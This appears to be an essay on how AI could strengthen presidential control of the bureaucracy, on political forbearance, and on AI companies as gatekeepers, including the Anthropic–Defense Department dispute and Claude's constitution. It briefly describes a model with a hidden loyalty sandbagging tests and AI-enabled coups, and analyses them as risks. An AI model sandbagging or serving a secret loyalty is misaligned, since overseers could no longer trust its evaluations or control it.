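Under the theory of the unitary executive, all executive power belongs to the president, who may therefore direct and dismiss the officials who use it. When Goldsmith interviewed Rozenshtein in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, Rozenshtein expected the Supreme Court to move the law in that direction, as it did the following year. But his argument starts from the view that no president could really supervise about three million civilian employees, whatever the Court said. Harry Truman made a similar point when he predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

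Rozenshtein thinks AI can solve this management problem. He imagines a system trained on the president's public statements. White House staff would keep it up to date by showing the president a sample of its decisions and asking for corrections. Officials throughout the government would have to clear their decisions with this "oracle." It would matter most in distant offices that no political appointee visits, and least in the White House, where aides already know what the president wants. Agencies could also automate many routine rulings. Rozenshtein says it would not be hard to build a model that scores every asylum application and to adjust it to approve nearly everyone or no one, depending on the president.

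In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) thinks the bigger change will come from information flowing up to a single system that advises the president. He mostly favors planning for such a system, but worries that a flattering model could create an echo chamber in the Oval Office. He notes that most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind the president.

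Jack Goldsmith, also a law professor, was skeptical. He asked whether any system could have predicted what Trump wanted in September 2025, when American forces had to decide whether to strike a suspected drug boat a second time. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable, but replied that the system only has to represent the president better than the current bureaucracy does. Goldsmith also pointed out that officials learn things from one another that the president doesn't know, so a sensible president would still delegate to experts. Rozenshtein ended up defending a more modest claim, that making a president even 10 percent more powerful would be a very big deal.

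Goldsmith objected mainly on democratic grounds, since voters elect the president but not the bureaucracy. Presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to control it, and if AI lets them succeed while obeying the law, it is hard to see why anyone should call the result a dictatorship. People who vote for a stricter or more generous asylum policy can reasonably expect to get it, and an official who quietly obstructs that policy is overruling them.

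Rozenshtein answered that this argument depends heavily on the condition "constrained by law" and that nobody yet knows how to guarantee it. He also asked people to imagine the same power in the hands of the president they fear most.

Goldsmith is right about policy choices that the law leaves to the president. His case is much weaker for illegal orders, because voters elect Congress too, and an official who refuses to break a statute is carrying out what Congress decided. It is weakest for officials who count votes, investigate corruption or decide whom to prosecute. A president can be responsive to voters only if they can find out what he has done and remove him, and tighter presidential control over these officials makes both harder.

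### What governments do now

The Lawfare scholars say that AI has yet to fundamentally transform the executive branch, and that the government is usually slow and clumsy at adopting software. But in an April 2025 memorandum, the White House told agencies to speed up their use of AI. The military has since released its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, and DiNapoli cites news reports indicating that senior army officials have begun using AI in their decisions.

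There has been at least one crude attempt at the kind of oversight Rozenshtein describes. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, emailed federal employees asking what five things they had done that week. Rozenshtein mentions press reports that the team had set up a language model to process the answers, but he doesn't know how far this got and calls the wider effort a shambles.

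Partisans outside government have also used such tools. Summerfield and colleagues describe EagleAI, software that activists used to challenge large numbers of voter registrations on unreliable evidence. At least one county in Georgia approved it for maintaining its voter rolls. Activists could file so many challenges just before a deadline that officials would have no time to review them.

These cases show that governments and activists want the tools, but not that AI is replacing officials on a scale that would weaken a check on the president. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses, but the number of entries doesn't show whether this is happening, because a tool that summarizes documents and a tool that recommends whom to investigate each count as one use.

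Most of the rest is forecast, and the forecasts make different assumptions. Forethought's scenarios require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offense. The Lawfare scholars think existing systems could bring about many of the risks they describe, and cheap selective enforcement seems to be one of these. In 2025, Rozenshtein described agents that could work for five to fifteen minutes at a time. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Goldsmith still doubted whether the federal government is competent enough to build anything like the oracle within three to five years. Rozenshtein agreed that it probably couldn't on the scale he had imagined, but thought a single office making one kind of decision, such as asylum, could start much sooner.

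## Can norms and gatekeepers restrain people who control advanced AI?

Some politicians hold back from hardball because they believe in the norm of forbearance. *Democracy by Deterrence* (Helmke, Kroeger and Paine, 2021) argues that even cynics have a reason to hold back, because the other side can retaliate. If Republicans make it harder for Democratic groups to vote, Democrats may do the same to Republican groups when they get the chance.

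### Why rivals hold back

A textbook repeated game, simpler than the model in that article, captures the core of the argument. In each round, two parties each choose between restraint and hardball. A party gets c when both show restraint, h when it alone plays hardball, and p when both do, where h is the largest and p the smallest. Each party values the next round d times as much as the current one, where d is between 0 and 1. Once either party plays hardball, both do so in every later round.

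A party that keeps to restraint gets c every round, which adds up to c/(1 − d). A party that breaks the norm gets h once and p from then on, or h + dp/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good when

d ≥ (h − c)/(h − p).

With illustrative values of c = 3, h = 5 and p = 1, the threshold is 2/4, so restraint lasts if each party cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one. If AI made one-sided hardball more rewarding and raised h to 9, the threshold would rise to 6/8, or 0.75. The parties would need more patience, but restraint could survive.

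All this assumes that the victim can retaliate. Suppose hardball brings permanent control with probability q, so that the winner gets h in every round, and otherwise leads to mutual hardball as before. Breaking the norm is now worth h + d[qh + (1 − q)p]/(1 − d). At d = 0.9, restraint is worth 30. With h = 5, hardball is worth 14 + 36q, so restraint fails once q exceeds about 0.44. With h = 9, hardball is worth 18 + 72q, so restraint fails once q exceeds about 0.17. In that second case, a party patient enough to show restraint in ordinary politics would break the norm for a one-in-five chance of permanent control. The threshold could be lower still, because a party that suspects its rival of planning the same thing has a reason to move first.

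The numbers are invented and show only the direction of the effect. The game leaves out sincere commitment, and a politician who thinks hardball is wrong may refuse it at any q. It also leaves out the public and treats each party as one person, although Roosevelt's court plan failed because his own party turned on him. In *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, Topaz (2026) adds people who excuse norm-breakers but blame anyone who confronts them. In his model, such people can sustain norm-breaking even if defenders of democracy would win a direct confrontation. There is evidence for each attitude separately, but nobody has tested whether the same people hold both.

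Helmke and colleagues are most concerned with unequal retaliation. In their model, the law limits how far each party can go, and deterrence collapses when one party can go much further than the other. They thought Democrats were largely powerless to answer Republican gerrymandering, according to the University of Rochester's *Why don’t all politicians resort to antidemocratic tactics to stay in power?* California's redistricting in response to Texas suggests that Democrats were more able to retaliate than that, although the prospect of it didn't stop Texas. AI could create the same inequality between parties with identical legal powers if only the one in office had a few thousand AI lawyers and investigators.

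### Reasons for hope, and what a large lead does to them

Forethought argues that even powerful people have an interest in limits, because none of them knows who will be in a position to seize power. Strict rules adopted today protect an executive against a competitor and a president against a successor. This reasoning works only while the race is close, because someone whose AI is far ahead of everyone else's has a good idea who would win and no longer needs the protection. Forethought expects that the first project to automate AI research could quickly pull ahead, and that a single government project could have a lead of many years. If uncertainty is to persuade leaders to agree to limits, they have to agree before anyone gains such a lead.

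Forethought also hopes that powerful actors will keep each other in check, but they can do so only if they see what the others are doing. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, no rule required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A model with a hidden loyalty could even deliberately underperform on tests so that outsiders underestimate it. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours her big worry is that society will lose the ability to understand what is happening, because technology changes too fast or because powerful people spread confusion. That would be especially bad for informal norms, because people can't ostracize a leader for something they never heard about and, unlike a court, they can't order anyone to hand over documents.

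Forethought's most persuasive argument is that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came along. Fujimori, who ran for president to publicize a senate campaign, fits this description well. If Forethought is right, safeguards could prevent most attempts, even if a determined leader could get around them. But a large lead in AI is an easy opportunity, and someone can acquire it without planning to. Forethought describes how a chief executive might demand unmonitored access to the company's best models just to work faster.

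### Who would the gatekeepers be?

"How Democracies Die" describes party leaders as gatekeepers who keep authoritarians off the ballot. AI companies, their boards and staff, and the officials who buy AI for the government are also gatekeepers, because they control access to advanced AI systems.

Gatekeepers of advanced AI are in a weaker position than the old party bosses. Rejecting extremists helped the bosses win elections, whereas an AI company that turns away a powerful customer loses money, and a competitor may take the contract. Procurement officials can write limits into contracts, but they work for the executive they would be restraining. Staff have influence while the company needs them, but Forethought expects that influence to fade as AI takes over their research.

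Boards have the clearest formal authority over a company's leader, but they may be unable to enforce their decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. Whether or not the board was right, employees who could have helped it check Altman took his side.

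Leaders of AI companies may also need restraining. Forethought lists them, along with heads of state and military officials, among those most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. The book doesn't cover this case, since a company's leaders need no party's nomination and never face voters. Forbearance also rests on parties taking turns in office, but a company that wins the race for advanced AI doesn't have to give its competitors a turn.

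### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The best test so far of an AI company as a gatekeeper is the dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall, while the two discussed putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, the department told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It said that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous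 warfare, and that AI made surveillance possible on a scale existing law was not written to address.

The department was asking only for lawful uses, and Anthropic wanted it to promise in writing not to use all of its legal power. *How Democracies Die* calls this kind of restraint forbearance.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on February 26. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated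 to the military.

The government has a serious argument that a company nobody elected shouldn't decide what an elected government may do. Hegseth said that the department's other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" it, and Amodei himself agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. People who dislike party bosses choosing candidates behind closed doors should have at least as many doubts about a company holding this kind of power. The argument justifies buying from another vendor, which the district court agreed the department was free to do, but it doesn't justify punishing Anthropic.

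The litigation split in two because Hegseth had used two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. On August 27, the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, denied it due process, and made an unlawful designation under one of the statutes. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also thought it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, since they had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security and kept negotiating with it afterward.

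On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority." In April the same judges had declined to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military AI purchases during a war. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

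If the appeals court is right, officials used a legal power to its full extent against a critic, and no written rule stopped them. If the district court is right, they broke the law, and a court took six months to give a final ruling. Either way, the department's move away from Anthropic was already about two-thirds complete in June, its chief technology officer said, according to MeriTalk.

Anthropic refused, but its refusal was a weaker check than it appeared. The limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. Refusal by one company also does little if others will sell. Belgium's Catholic Party could shut out Rex because the Liberals and Socialists joined it, whereas Hegseth could point to vendors who had never raised the issue.

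Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired senior officers, 149 former judges and several technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Reactions like this sustain an informal norm. But the employees wrote in a personal capacity, so their brief didn't commit their companies to refuse anything. Anthropic argues that the appeals ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. That seems right, and the next company that considers refusing now has to expect to lose more than the contract.

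### Promises and laws

In 2023, leading AI companies also made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about their own conduct, on matters such as testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to run a model without its maker's consent, the average was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Because the study relies on disclosure, a zero may only mean that a company didn't disclose its security measures, but outsiders can't hold a company to a promise if they can't tell whether it has kept it.

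California turned part of this voluntary practice into law. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks, as several already did, and to follow them. It protects whistleblowers, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which addresses some of the secrecy that worries Forethought. But the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a company could comply fully without considering whether its models could help someone seize power. The state legislature could repeal the law, and Congress could override it.

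### Building restraint into the AI

If human officials can't be relied on to refuse illegal orders, law-following AI might restore that one protection. The Lawfare scholars also ask whether government systems could be designed to comply with court orders automatically, or to report abuses to Congress. It is less clear what such a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when authorities disagree about what the law is.

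A more basic problem is that hardball is legal. A law-following AI would have refused to help Fujimori dissolve congress, but it would have drafted Orbán's electoral rules and checked them for mistakes. Helmke and Paine (2022), in *When Strong Institutions Undermine Strong Democracies*, warn that politicians can use a constitution to undermine democracy. An AI that follows every valid rule makes this tactic more reliable. Law-following AI therefore replaces officials' refusal to break the law, but not their refusal to violate unwritten norms.

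A developer can remove a model's law-following behavior by retraining it, and a president can order agencies to buy a more obedient model. Congress could require law-following behavior in every AI model the government buys, and a president would then have to get the requirement repealed or defy it. The Lawfare scholars treat the extent of Congress's power to impose such a requirement as an open question.

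Model specifications can go further than the law. Forethought wants them to forbid AI from helping with coups or planting secret loyalties, which may not be illegal. In its constitution for Claude, a model specification published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution absolutely bans helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to consider whether the person seeking power uses a fair process, acts openly, and remains accountable to courts, elections and the press. Anthropic adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them, which is close to asking an AI for forbearance.

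Such rules are hard to apply to backsliding because a request to audit one donor looks like routine work, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of requests. Forethought therefore recommends that companies also keep logs and review them later. Training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow Anthropic's constitution, and clever users may find ways around it. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company says some specialized models don't fully fit it, so a military version might behave differently.

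Anthropic can also rewrite Claude's constitution at any time. Claude may refuse an order from the company, but the company could train the next Claude to comply. Publishing the constitution makes it harder to change quietly, at least for the models it covers. A government that dislikes the rules can pressure Anthropic to change them, or it can buy another model.

Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no company could take control through a hidden loyalty in its AI. In the Anthropic dispute, having other vendors protected the department from depending on one company, but it also made that company's refusal easy to ignore. Buying from several suppliers is a good defense against a treacherous company, but it does little to stop a lawless president unless the suppliers all insist on the same limits. The department can also abandon the policy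 by giving most of the work to one supplier or by blacklisting the others.

The remaining proposal is to give legislatures, courts and independent auditors access to AI as good as the executive's. This restores the ability to retaliate in the repeated game without requiring anyone to be virtuous. The United States made a start in August 2025, when Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA) announced an agreement to supply Claude to all three branches of government. But the GSA is part of the executive branch, so a president could try to cut off the AI that Congress and the courts would use to check him. Congress could buy access under its own contract, which no president could cancel alone, although he could still threaten the supplier.
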